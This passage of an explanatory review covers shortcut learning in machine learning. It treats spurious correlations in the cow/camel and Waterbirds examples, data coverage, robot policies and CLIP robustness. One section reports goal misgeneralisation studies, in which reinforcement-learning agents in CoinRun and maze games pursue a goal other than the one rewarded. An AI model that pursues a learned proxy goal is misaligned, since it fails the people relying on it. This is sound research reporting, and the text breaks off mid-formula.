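# Whether a machine learning model's most important features rest on a representative range of its training data

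## What it means for a model to rely on a feature and for data to cover it

A machine learning model is a computer program whose rule for answering comes from examples, not from a programmer. To build one that tells cows from camels, developers gather photographs, give each the correct answer (its label), and run a training procedure that adjusts the model until its answers match the labels. The developers don't specify which properties of a photograph to use, so the model may use the animal's shape, the colour of the ground, or a photographer's stamp in the corner, as long as this produces the right answers during training. A model that relies on the ground or the stamp can then give wrong answers on later photographs in which that property no longer goes with the animal.

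Researchers call this shortcut learning, learning a spurious correlation, or the Clever Hans effect. Hans was a horse in Germany in the early 1900s that tapped out answers to arithmetic problems. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to slight involuntary movements by the questioner. Hans got 89% of his answers right when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) treats these names as labels for one problem, which separate lines of research had studied without much contact.

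A narrow range of training examples is the obvious suspect. Whether it is the right one is hard to settle without some exact terms.

### How training picks a feature

A feature is any property of the input that a model can compute and use, such as the outline of an animal, the background of an image, or the length of a text. A model's reliance on a feature is how much its output changes when that feature changes and the rest of the input stays the same. For example, if a photograph shows a cow in a meadow, and replacing only the meadow with sand changes the model's answer from "cow" to "camel", the model relies on the background.

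*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gave the cow and camel example its usual form. Most pictures of cows are taken in green pastures and most pictures of camels in deserts, and a network trained on them then fails on cows standing on a beach. To see why, suppose a collection of 1,000 photographs has 475 cows on grass, 25 cows on sand, 475 camels on sand and 25 camels on grass. One rule uses only the background, labeling any animal on grass a cow and any animal on sand a camel. Another uses only the animal's shape and is right 90% of the time in every setting; its errors come from animals that are far away or partly hidden.

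| Photographs | Number | Background rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 475 | 100% right | 90% right |
| Cows on sand | 25 | 0% | 90% |
| Camels on sand | 475 | 100% | 90% |
| Camels on grass | 25 | 0% | 90% |
| All, as collected | 1,000 | 95% | 90% |
| All, with 250 of each kind | 1,000 | 50% | 90% |

Standard training looks for the model with the lowest average error on the training examples, a principle known as empirical risk minimisation:

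average training error = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of examples, xᵢ is an input, yᵢ its label, f(xᵢ) the model's answer, and ℓ a loss, a number that is small for a good answer and large for a bad one. The procedure takes a batch of examples and calculates, for each of the model's internal numbers, whether a small increase or a small decrease would lower the average loss. It shifts each number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this with the next batch, many thousands of times. No term in the formula specifies which feature a good answer should come from, so a feature matters only through its predictivity, the share of training examples in which it points to the correct label. The background has a predictivity of 95% and the shape 90%, so the formula favours the background rule. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives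 a similar explanation, that background colour is easy to use and relying on it adds almost nothing to the loss.

A real network can weigh both cues. Suppose it does so as well as probability theory allows. When a photograph shows a cow's shape on grass, the two cues agree and the probability of a cow is 99.4%. When the shape suggests a camel and the ground is grass, the odds are 0.95 × 0.10 for a cow against 0.05 × 0.90 for a camel, which makes a cow 68% likely. The background decides the answer whenever the cues disagree, so the best possible combination of the two gives the same answers as the background rule. Even a perfect learner, given this collection and this objective, would call a camel on grass a cow when it has to choose one label.

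Whether that matters depends on distribution shift, which is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. If new photographs come in the same proportions as the old ones, the background rule still makes 50 mistakes per thousand, while the shape rule makes 100. The two rules make the same number of mistakes when a tenth of the photographs are exceptions, and if the four groups are equal in size, the background rule is wrong half the time, which is no better than guessing at random.

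### When a feature counts as spurious

A core feature is one that the task itself ties to the label, so that it still predicts the label after deployment. A spurious feature, or shortcut, predicts the label in the training data but not reliably where people use the model. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, turn this into a pair of conditions about conditional independence. In terms of probabilities, with y for the label:

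- in training, P(y | core, spurious) ≠ P(y | core)
- in deployment, P(y | core, spurious) = P(y | core)

Once the core feature is known, the spurious feature still adds information about the label in training but adds none in deployment. In the original collection of cow photographs, for example, a photograph is 90% likely to show a cow if all we know is that it contains a cow's shape. Learning that the ground is grass raises this probability to 99.4%, and learning that it is sand lowers it to 32%. With four equal groups, the probability stays at 90% whatever the ground looks like.

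Tanaka and colleagues also give an example in which some information is indisputably irrelevant. Their models predict which of two optimisation algorithms will do better on a given mathematical problem. Both algorithms use only the order of the values they find, so stretching the values without reordering them does not change which algorithm does better. A model with a full set of descriptors of the problem scored an R² of 0.85 on ordinary test problems, where 1 would be perfect prediction, and 0.23 on stretched ones. A model restricted to descriptors that stretching does not change scored 0.45 on both. Part of the unrestricted model's lead on ordinary problems therefore came from information that the algorithms do not use.

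The definition has two awkward consequences. First, it can apply only where the core feature leaves some doubt about the label. If the shape always determined the label, the background could add no information and would not count as spurious, even if a network used it heavily. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) treats this as the standard setting, with core features that predict the label perfectly in training and spurious features that predict it imperfectly. Second, whether a feature is spurious depends on where the model is used. If a model is used only on photographs in the same proportions as its training data, the definition counts none of its features as spurious.

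Steinmann and colleagues instead call a correlation spurious if it runs through a feature that is not relevant to solving the task as intended, however strong or stable the correlation is. If the task were to sort pictures by habitat rather than by animal, the background would be the relevant feature and the animal would be the shortcut. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no single formal definition, and proposes one that compares two features by the model's performance on examples where they conflict.

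Statisticians have a simpler definition, in which a spurious correlation is one that is not causal. For *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) coded 65 machine learning papers in a first round and found very few that relied on causal definitions. Non-causal correlations can be useful. The tidal range and the brightness of the night both follow the moon, so one helps to predict the other even though neither causes the other. Bell and Wang argue that researchers object to a correlation when it fails one of four practical tests: it should be relevant to the task, it should hold on new data, a person would use it, and using it should do no social or ethical harm. The tests can disagree. Using the grass behind a cow to identify it fails on relevance and on new data, but people also use surroundings to recognise things, and misclassifying a cow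 does no social or ethical harm.

The test on new data matters most for the question of training data, and a single collection of photographs cannot settle it. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that separate collections might. If 80% of the cows stand on grass in one country's photographs and 90% in another's, the link between cow and grass varies by place, which suggests it will not hold elsewhere. The link between cow and cow-shape should hold in both. Developers usually shuffle their sources together before training, which discards the information needed to compare them.

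### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Many experiments use datasets where everyone agrees what the shortcut is, which avoids disputes over definitions. The best-known is Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of existing photographs and pasting them onto scenes of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of each kind appear on the matching background.

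In this literature, a group is the set of examples that share both a label and a value of the possibly spurious feature. The Waterbirds dataset has four groups. *ExMap* (Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer, 2024) lists their training counts: 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land, for a total of 4,795. A rule that used only the background would classify 4,555 of these correctly, or 95%. The test set splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds so that the rare groups are large enough to measure.

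Average accuracy can hide a complete failure on 56 photographs, so researchers report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, set the two objectives side by side: ordinary training lowers the loss averaged over all groups, while worst-group loss is the maximum over the groups, and a model can do well on the first and badly on the second. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on Waterbirds, it reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. (The average weights the groups by their shares in the training set.)

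In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, the network that scored 60.0% had labelled every training photograph correctly, including the 56 of waterbirds on land, but it had not learned what would carry over to other waterbirds on land. Another network, whose training they stopped early, scored 93.8% on average and 6.7% on its worst group, close to the 95% and 0% expected from a rule that used only the background.

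Worst-group accuracy is an indirect measure of reliance. A model can score badly on a group because the group's images are hard or because it saw few of them. Difficulty is a weak explanation in Waterbirds, since the experimenters chose the backgrounds and divided each kind of bird evenly between them for the test. It is harder to rule out in datasets of natural photographs. Waterbirds is small and artificial, but *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes it as a standard benchmark and uses it because an experimenter can set the correlation between bird type and background.

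### Representative data and coverage

People who find that a model relies on the background often conclude that its training data were not representative. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021) records two meanings of the word, which lead to different remedies. Representative data can be data that match some outside population, or data that hold enough examples of every relevant group. In *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) call the first reflection, in which the data keep the population's proportions, and the second coverage. Below, "representative" means only the first.

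The 1,000 cow and camel photographs may be perfectly representative. If 95% of the world's cow pictures show grass and 95% of its camel pictures show sand, a model trained on a collection with the same proportions still learns to tell the animals apart by background. Steinmann and colleagues call such a correlation world-induced. A sampling-induced correlation comes from how the data were collected, as when every photograph of a waterbird happens to carry a photographer's signature and no photograph of a landbird does. Better sampling removes the signature correlation but not the grass one, which is also present in the world's pictures.

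Coverage requires enough examples of each combination, however common that combination is in the world. One measure that Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard describe is the Shannon entropy of the groups, −Σ sᵢ log sᵢ, where sᵢ is the share of group i. It is highest when all shares are equal. With logarithms to base 2, the original collection has an entropy of 1.29 bits over its four groups, and the equalised one has 2. But the original collection has 500 cows and 500 camels, so its entropy over the animals alone is the maximum of 1 bit, and the same is true of the backgrounds alone. A developer who checks one attribute at a time will therefore miss the shortage of some combinations.

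The number of combinations also grows quickly. Ten features with two values each give 1,024 combinations, more than there are photographs in the collection. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite an attempt to balance the people shown in ImageNet, a large image collection, that could balance only one attribute at a time because the subcategories became too small. *Coverage-aware Semantic Representation Learning for Underrepresented Visual Concepts* (2026) reports that, in the bird photographs from which Waterbirds draws, 53.9% of the pairings of a class with a visual attribute had no training examples. Many of these pairings presumably do not occur in nature, because a species has only certain wing colours, so the figure overstates the gap. Counting the missing combinations therefore requires first deciding which ones are relevant.

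That decision is hard to automate. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) examines methods that select examples to cover the clusters in a model's internal description of the data. These methods fail on Waterbirds, where that description does not capture the groups that matter. Adding more data does not guarantee coverage either. Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners for *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*. One described synthetic data generated from a few real samples, in which the new points all cluster around the old ones, so the dataset grows but still has almost no examples near the boundary between the classes. The interviews also suggest that practitioners are moving towards judging data by its coverage. For foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, participants judged representativeness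 by whether the data cover the situations in which a system must behave safely.

A collection equalised for coverage misrepresents how often cows stand on grass, and a model that relies on shape as a result will make more mistakes in total on photographs in the natural proportions. Even so, fifty errors that all fall on the same two groups may be worse than a hundred spread over everyone. Deciding which is worse requires a judgement about how the model will be used, which can't be made from the data.

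A model is also not guaranteed to learn from every combination present in its data. A strict Noah's Ark standard requires one example from each relevant part of the population. The original cow and camel collection meets that standard with 24 examples to spare, and the 56 waterbirds on land also meet it.

### Two questions and four answers

Whether a model's main features rest on a representative range of data therefore depends on whether the training data contained the needed range of examples and whether the model drew on that range. Given a list of relevant combinations, a developer can check the first by counting. The second requires tests of the trained model, because a model can learn little from examples that were present, as happened with the exceptions in Waterbirds. When there are no exceptions and background and bird always agree, the labels give no basis for preferring either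 one, as *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* points out. A model may still end up using the bird, but for some reason other than the labels.

There are four competing explanations for why a model relies on one feature rather than another. The first is that training absorbs whatever correlations the examples contain, so a model uses an image's background if the background correlates with the label in those examples. The second is that models rely on the features that are easiest to learn. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves for one small network that a simple spurious feature can suppress a more complex real one. The third, from *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022), is that networks often learn the core feature well enough but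 give it too little weight in their last layer. The fourth is that many different models fit the same data equally well, and accidents of training, such as the random numbers it starts from, determine which one a developer gets.

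## The view that the range of the data decides which features are used

Some people think the range of the training data decides which features a model relies on. Their main claim is that changing the data can change those features, even if the network and the training procedure stay the same. For example, if a network uses the grass behind a cow only because grass predicts the label, it should stop doing so once it is trained on photographs in which grass doesn't predict the label. Anyone who controls the data can test this.

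In the original cow and camel collection, an adjustment that ties grass to "cow" lowers the loss on 475 photographs and raises it on 25, so training makes the adjustment. With 250 photographs that fit this link and 250 that contradict it, the gain disappears, but the animal's shape remains as useful as before. On this view, a model relies on a shortcut because its training data contained too few exceptions to cancel the shortcut's benefit.

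### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave an early demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using a video game called CoinRun. They trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns ten points for reaching a coin, which is the only way to score. During training the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers then placed it at random, the agent still dodged the obstacles but ran to the end of the level, usually without going for the coin. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent's skills carry over to new situations but it uses them to pursue something other than what training rewarded.

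The training set had 100,000 software-generated levels with different layouts, and only the coin's position stayed the same. When Langosco and colleagues trained new agents with the coin placed at random in just 2% of levels, the agents became far more likely to go for it, and randomising its position in more levels increased that likelihood further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar result with less variation in the coin's position. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to reach coins anywhere in the level.

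This failure is easy to underestimate, because an agent that ignores the coin often bumps into it. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, the standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a program that only cycled through rightward moves and jumps collected it in 55.50%.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three maze games in which a wrong goal, such as "go to the corner", usually earns the same reward as the right one, "go to the cheese". They varied the share of training levels where the two goals require different behavior, from 0.001% to 10%. Under ordinary training, agents in two of the games kept pursuing the wrong goal until the share reached about 10%. In the third, they stopped doing so at about 1%.

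They also proved a theorem that explains why a few exceptions may not be enough. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the two goals call for different behavior on a share α of levels. An agent that always pursues the wrong goal still gets the best possible score on the other levels, so its average falls short of the best possible by at most α. Training gets within some margin ε of the best average. If α is no larger than ε, the agent with the wrong goal is an acceptable result of training. The theorem shows only that training could produce such an agent, but in the experiments it sometimes did.

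Abdel Sadek and colleagues then tried a training method that repeatedly selects the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score. In the game with cheese in the corner, every version of this method worked when separating levels made up 1% of the supply, a tenth of what ordinary training needed. The supply of levels was the same, but the agent practised on the separating levels more often. This supports the data view if it is amended to say that what matters is how often a learner trains on exceptions such as these, which can differ from how often they occur in the collection.

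### What happens when datasets are merged

Robotics researchers can't vary their training data as freely as game designers can, because a laboratory usually films its own robot arm, in its own room, doing a short list of tasks. To get enough data, they pool recordings from many laboratories. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* that this pooling is itself a source of shortcuts, even if each laboratory's data are sound.

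Xing and colleagues' main case is Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of over a million recorded episodes. In a simulator, they instructed three robot control models trained on it to put a spoon on a towel, a task found in one of the collection's sources. All three models instead went to pick up a can of Coke, a task found only in another source. The researchers conclude that the models had learned to choose a task based on irrelevant features of the scene, without using the instruction.

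To describe the collection, they defined two measures. Each starts from the first image of an episode, which pretrained image networks convert into a list of numbers of fixed length. For two such lists a and b, the quantity exp(−t‖a − b‖²) is 1 if they are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart, with t setting how fast. Then:

diversity = 1 / (average of exp(−t‖a − b‖²) over pairs from the same source)

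disparity = 1 / (average of exp(−t‖a − b‖²) over pairs from different sources)

A source made of identical images has a diversity of 1, the lowest possible value. Xing and colleagues computed the measures for 27 sources in Open X-Embodiment and for common image datasets such as ImageNet. Every robot source was far less diverse than the image datasets. Even DROID, a recent source designed to increase variety, was less diverse by several orders of magnitude. The sources also had little in common, and Xing and colleagues call such a collection fragmented. Only 165 of the 182,158 distinct tasks appeared in more than one source.

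### How fragmentation makes a cue informative

Why should fragmentation produce shortcuts? Xing and colleagues answer with information theory. Let u be a factor that matters, such as the task in the instruction, and v one that should not, such as the camera's viewpoint. The entropy H(u) is the uncertainty about u in bits; if u has n equally likely values, it is log₂ n. The mutual information I(u, v) is the number of bits that knowing v removes from the uncertainty about u. Dividing it by the average of the two entropies puts it on a scale from 0, where the factors are unrelated, to 1, where each determines the other:

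normalised mutual information = 2 I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v))

Now merge two sources of equal size that share no tasks and no viewpoints, and suppose that within each source every viewpoint goes equally well with every task. Seeing the viewpoint then reveals which source an episode came from, and nothing more about the task. Telling two equally likely sources apart is worth exactly 1 bit, so I(u, v) = 1. The uncertainty about the task is the average uncertainty within a source plus 1 bit for not knowing the source, and the same goes for the viewpoint. If C is the sum of the four within-source entropies (tasks and viewpoints, in each of two sources), the two totals add up to C/2 + 2, and the formula becomes

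normalised mutual information = 4 / (C + 4)

| Equally likely tasks and viewpoints in each source | C, in bits | Uncertainty about the task, in bits | Removed by knowing the viewpoint | Normalised mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of each | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 of each | 8 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 16 of each | 16 | 5 | 1 | 0.20 |

In every row, the viewpoint gives 1 bit of information about the task. With one task per source, that bit is enough to identify the task, so the robot can ignore the instruction. With 16 tasks per source, the viewpoint only narrows 32 tasks to 16, and training can lower the loss further only by using the instruction.

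The measure is an imperfect guide to this, however. For example, two sources could each have a single task filmed from 16 viewpoints. C is again 8 and the value 0.33, but the viewpoint still identifies the task every time. If varying the viewpoint in this way makes a model drop the shortcut, the reason may be that 16 scattered viewpoints are harder to learn as a cue than one, since the shortcut still works on the training data.

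Overlap between the sources should weaken the cue more directly. A viewpoint that both laboratories use no longer reveals which one made the recording. Xing and colleagues measure the overlap, O, by adding up four shares: for each source, the share of episodes with a viewpoint that the other source also has, and the share with a task that the other also has. O runs from 0 to 4, and they derive an upper bound:

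normalised mutual information ≤ (4 − O) / (C + 4 − O)

With four tasks and four viewpoints per source and no overlap, the bound is 0.33, as before. If half of each source's episodes use shared viewpoints, O is 1 and the bound drops to 3/11, or 0.27. If half the tasks are shared as well, it drops to 0.2.

The bound holds only if each shared value is equally common in both sources, a condition the proof leaves out. Suppose both sources contain tasks A and B and viewpoints A and B, but task A and viewpoint A each make up 90% of the first source and 10% of the second. The sources share every value, so O is 4 and the bound is 0. Yet the viewpoint matches the task in 82% of episodes, and the normalised mutual information is 0.32. Waterbirds has the same defect, since both backgrounds occur with both kinds of bird but in very unequal numbers. Merging sources that share some values is therefore not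 enough to remove a shortcut.

### Experiments with simulated and real robots

Xing and colleagues tested these ideas in LIBERO, a simulator in which a robot arm moves a bowl onto a red plate. Each of the ten tasks has a different starting position for the bowl and an instruction to match. Each training set combined two artificial sources, and each source paired its own set of starting positions with its own range of camera angles. Every task had 200 demonstrations. For the test, the researchers swapped the pairings, so that a robot relying on the camera angle would reach for the wrong place.

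They then changed one property of the data at a time: the width of each range of angles, the distance between the two ranges, the number of starting positions in each source, and whether the two sets of positions were separate or intermingled. They tested a small model that takes no instructions, a mid-sized one that does, and π0, a larger model that had already trained on large robot datasets. All three initially relied entirely on the camera angle and never succeeded on the swapped pairings. More variety within the sources, or less distance between them, reduced this reliance and then led to some successes. The exception was that more starting positions did not help the model without instructions, presumably because it had no other way to determine which task it should do.

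These results show that changing the data alone can determine whether the same model uses a shortcut. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens in practice, because Xing and colleagues chose the camera angles for each model to capture the point where its behaviour changes.

In the trial with a real arm, two cameras stood at different positions. The researchers recorded 20 demonstrations of putting a tissue bag on a plate from the left camera, and 20 of doing the same with a snack bag from the right. Both bags lay on the table each time, so only the instruction specified which to move. The researchers fine-tuned π0 on these recordings (continued its training on them), then swapped the cameras. People watched videos of the attempts and gave each a shortcut score: 1 if the robot clearly went for the object that usually went with that camera, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous, and 0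 if it tried to follow the instruction, successfully or not.

| Training data for π0 | Average shortcut score | Success on swapped pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one camera each | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| The same, plus a third object filmed from both cameras | 0 | 0.75 |
| The same two objects, plus computer-generated views from the other camera | 0.15 | 0.55 |

Xing and colleagues call the third object a bridge between the sources. The result is striking because the bridge data left the original correlation in place. The tissue bag still appeared only with the left camera and the snack bag only with the right. But each camera now went with two tasks, so the camera alone no longer determined the task. If the third object accounts for half of each source, the normalised mutual information falls from 1 to 0.4.

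Each condition had only ten trials. The researchers also did not test an equal number of extra demonstrations that didn't link the cameras, so some of the gain in success may have come from having more data. More data is a less likely explanation for the shortcut score, given what happened when the researchers added variety of the wrong kind.

### Why the factors must vary independently

In that experiment, they returned to the simulator and raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten. This made the data more diverse in the ordinary sense, but each of the ten tasks had its own viewpoint, and the mid-sized model's success on new combinations dropped to zero.

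This follows from the formula. With two viewpoints and five tasks at each, C is 4.64 bits and the normalised mutual information is 0.46. With ten viewpoints matched one to one with ten tasks, the normalised mutual information is 1. The diversity measure depends only on the images, so it rises even as the viewpoint becomes a perfect cue to the task. Some individual sources in Open X-Embodiment also contain such correlations. In one, people moved about in the background while the laboratory worked through its tasks, so the backgrounds became correlated with the tasks.

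So the number of viewpoints, or of values of any other single factor, is a poor guide. The irrelevant factor has to vary independently of the relevant one, so that a learner cannot predict the second from the first. Since nobody can cover every combination, Xing and colleagues advise systematically varying the factors over which the model needs to generalise and holding fixed those that are unimportant or hard to vary.

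Some later robot experiments support this view. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) compared training on more scenes with one object against training on more objects with one scene each. More scenes helped most with new scenes, and more objects helped most with new objects. With one training method, however, the robot did worse on unseen objects than before any extra training when it practised on one or four objects, and better only when it practised on eight. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) separated the effects of variety and quantity in experiments on artificial data. When a measure of variety rose from 0.1 to 0.6, a method's accuracy at picking out the right features rose from 0.20 to 1.0. Once variety was high, going from 200 to 2,000 examples brought diminishing returns.

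### Where CLIP's robustness came from

Much of the support for the data view came from work on a far larger model, CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images with accompanying text from the web. Earlier image models trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a new test set collected by nearly the same procedure. CLIP lost about 6, and it also held up well on sketches and on objects photographed at odd angles. CLIP differed from the earlier models in several ways, so the reason for its robustness was unclear.

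Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, the kind of images in it, the use of text in training, the use of text prompts in testing, and the loss function. Models that do better on ImageNet also tend to do better on other tests. To account for this, the researchers plotted many ordinary models' accuracy on a new test against their accuracy on ImageNet and fitted a curve. A model's effective robustness is how far its accuracy on the new test is above that curve.

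The size of the training set did not explain CLIP's robustness. In earlier studies, models trained on random subsets of the same images were less accurate but stayed on the same curve relating accuracy to robustness. To isolate the effect of the text, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr captions for 463,622 ImageNet photographs and trained the same kind of image network twice on those photographs, once with captions and once with class labels. The two versions were equally robust, and both were much less robust than CLIP. Changing the prompts or the loss function did not explain the gap either.

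Fang and colleagues then used a set of 15 million Flickr photographs that was known to produce robust models under CLIP training. They trained one model on the photographs alone, then taught it the classes with labels made by searching the captions for class names. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests. A CLIP model trained on the same collection scored 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two had similar effective robustness. Fang and colleagues concluded that the training distribution was almost the only thing that mattered for robustness. Captions help indirectly, because they let developers use a wide range of images without labelling them by hand.

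This leaves open which property of the web images helped CLIP. They might have included near-copies of the test images. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removed the training images most similar to the test sets, and CLIP still did well, but many other sketches and paintings remained in the training data. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) built a training set of 57 million images from which they had filtered out all drawings, paintings and other renditions. A CLIP model trained on it did much worse on renditions. Such images made up at least 7.9% of the web collection they started from, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. A good part of CLIP's success on sketches therefore came from training data that covered sketches.

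In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) found that the wrong sort of coverage can reduce accuracy. They trained CLIP models on controlled mixtures and tested them on sketches of classes the models had never seen sketched. Training on photographs alone gave 19.5% accuracy. Adding clip art, paintings and other styles, but no sketches, raised it to 30.1%. Also adding sketches of some of the possible classes lowered it to 28.1%. Kempf and colleagues suggested that the model had learned to assign any sketch to one of the classes it had seen sketched. To check, they replaced those sketches with sketches of things that were not possible answers in the test, and accuracy rose to 36.9%. As in the ten-viewpoint problem, the style of a picture had become informative about its class.

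All of this work measures accuracy on unfamiliar images, which is only indirect evidence of which features a model uses. Kempf and colleagues also note that CLIP can still be vulnerable to spurious correlations.

### When people choose the features

In many systems that make decisions about people, such as those for loans or college admission, developers choose the features before training begins. A common reason to leave a feature out is that too few people have it to estimate its effect. In *Uniqueness-Aware Feature Engineering for Representing Humans in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Elstner and Potthast (2026) study a simple rule based on this idea, in which the developer keeps every feature whose prevalence reaches a threshold. A feature's prevalence is the share of people who report it as relevant to their case.

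Prevalence depends on the size of the group to which a feature matters, so a threshold can exclude features that matter to small groups. Suppose 30% of a group report a feature that nobody else reports. If the group makes up 5% of the population, the feature's prevalence is 0.30 × 0.05, or 1.5%, and it fails a threshold of 2%. If the group made up 60% of the population, the prevalence would be 18%.

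Elstner and Potthast studied the effect in an artificial population of 400 people and 570 possible features, divided into four groups. They kept a feature only if at least 2% of the population, or eight people, reported it. Eight people made up 3% of the largest group (237 members) but 36% of the smallest (22 members). On average, the largest group kept 93.5% of its features and the smallest kept 70.8%, yet accuracy was almost the same for both, at 73.4% and 72.7%. This shows that average accuracy can look good even when a group loses almost a third of the information its members consider relevant. It doesn't show that the lost features were unimportant, because the smallest group had so few people and the data were invented.

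A representative sample does not prevent this, and doubling the data in the same proportions would leave the prevalence at 1.5%. A developer could instead apply the threshold within each group, but would first have to work out which groups matter, and a small group would still have few cases to estimate from.

Network training has no explicit threshold, but a group as small as the waterbirds on land, 1.2% of their training set, has similarly little weight in the average loss.

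### Where the same data lead to different features

Models trained on the same data can rely on different features, so the range of the data does not fully decide which features are used. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) applied the two-viewpoint design of Xing and colleagues to a wider choice of robot models. Some, including π0, took the shortcut, but SmolVLA, a much smaller model, did not at any of three distances between the viewpoints. The researchers then replaced the part of SmolVLA that processes images and language with equivalents from other models and trained on the same demonstrations. Most replacements did worse, and with the one that had the best average score on general benchmarks, the robot often took the shortcut and seldom succeeded.

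They also traced the computation inside the models. In the early layers of each model they examined, the image shifted the computation towards the task usually paired with that viewpoint. In SmolVLA, the instruction shifted it back in later layers. In the models prone to shortcuts, this correction was weak or even in the wrong direction.

Someone who holds the data view can fairly reply that the interchangeable parts had already been trained on other collections of images and text, so the difference may come from that data and not from the design of the models. Gerigk and colleagues did not separate the two. But anyone who makes this reply must give up the idea that a developer can predict a model's features from the data in hand.

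The view cannot explain which of two features a model will use when the two always occur together in training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the yellow gem 89% of the time.

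## The view that models prefer whichever features are easiest to learn

When two features always agree in training, as they did for the maze agent, a common view is that the model uses whichever is easier for it to learn. In its strong form, this view also holds that a network may rely on the less predictive of two features because the more predictive one takes longer to learn.

Most of the evidence comes from artificial datasets in which researchers separately control how well each feature predicts the label (its predictivity) and how easily a given learner can extract and use it (its availability). A photograph's overall colour, for example, is much more available to an image network than the number of petals on a small flower, even if both predict the species equally well.

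### Setting predictivity and availability by hand

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, generated each example from two hidden numbers, a core feature z_c and a shortcut z_s. For an example with label y, which is +1 or −1, each number is drawn from a normal distribution with mean y × μ and variance 1. A larger μ makes the number's sign match the label more often. They chose a predictivity of 0.9 for the core feature, meaning its sign matches the label 90% of the time, which corresponds to a μ of 1.28.

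The network does not receive these two numbers directly. Hermann and colleagues spread each of them over a list of 100 numbers and added the lists together:

x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c

Here w_s and w_c are random directions and each α is an amplification factor. A high α represents a feature that is large or recurs in many places, such as a background that fills more pixels than a bird. The researchers also varied the nesting depth, which is the number of random nonlinear layers a feature passes through before entering the input. A network must undo more layers to recover a more deeply nested feature.

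They trained networks on 3,200 examples and tested them on a grid of 900 combinations of z_s and z_c. Their score for reliance is +1 if a model's answers follow only the shortcut and −1 if they follow only the core feature. Then:

shortcut bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the statistically optimal classifier

The subtraction is necessary because even the optimal classifier makes some use of the shortcut. The core feature has a predictivity of 0.9 and the shortcut 0.85, and the researchers set the correlation between them to 0.6. Under these conditions, the optimal classifier gives the core feature about 2.5 times the weight of the shortcut. Using the shortcut as well as the core feature raises accuracy only from 90% to 90.7%.

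Networks nevertheless preferred the shortcut when its amplification was 64 times that of the core feature. Amplifying a feature adds no information about the label, so predictivity cannot explain this preference. The bias grew when the researchers added layers to the network or nested the core feature more deeply than the shortcut. It was much weaker in linear networks, which can only add up weighted inputs. A linear model has a single best set of weights on overlapping data like these, and training moves towards it whatever the features' size.

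Hermann and colleagues also analysed very wide two-layer networks mathematically, using a known approximation called the neural tangent kernel. The kernel measures how far a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. In a linear network, sensitivity to the two features did not depend on their amplification. In a network of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, the difference in sensitivity had the same sign as

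α_s² μ_s² − α_c² μ_c²

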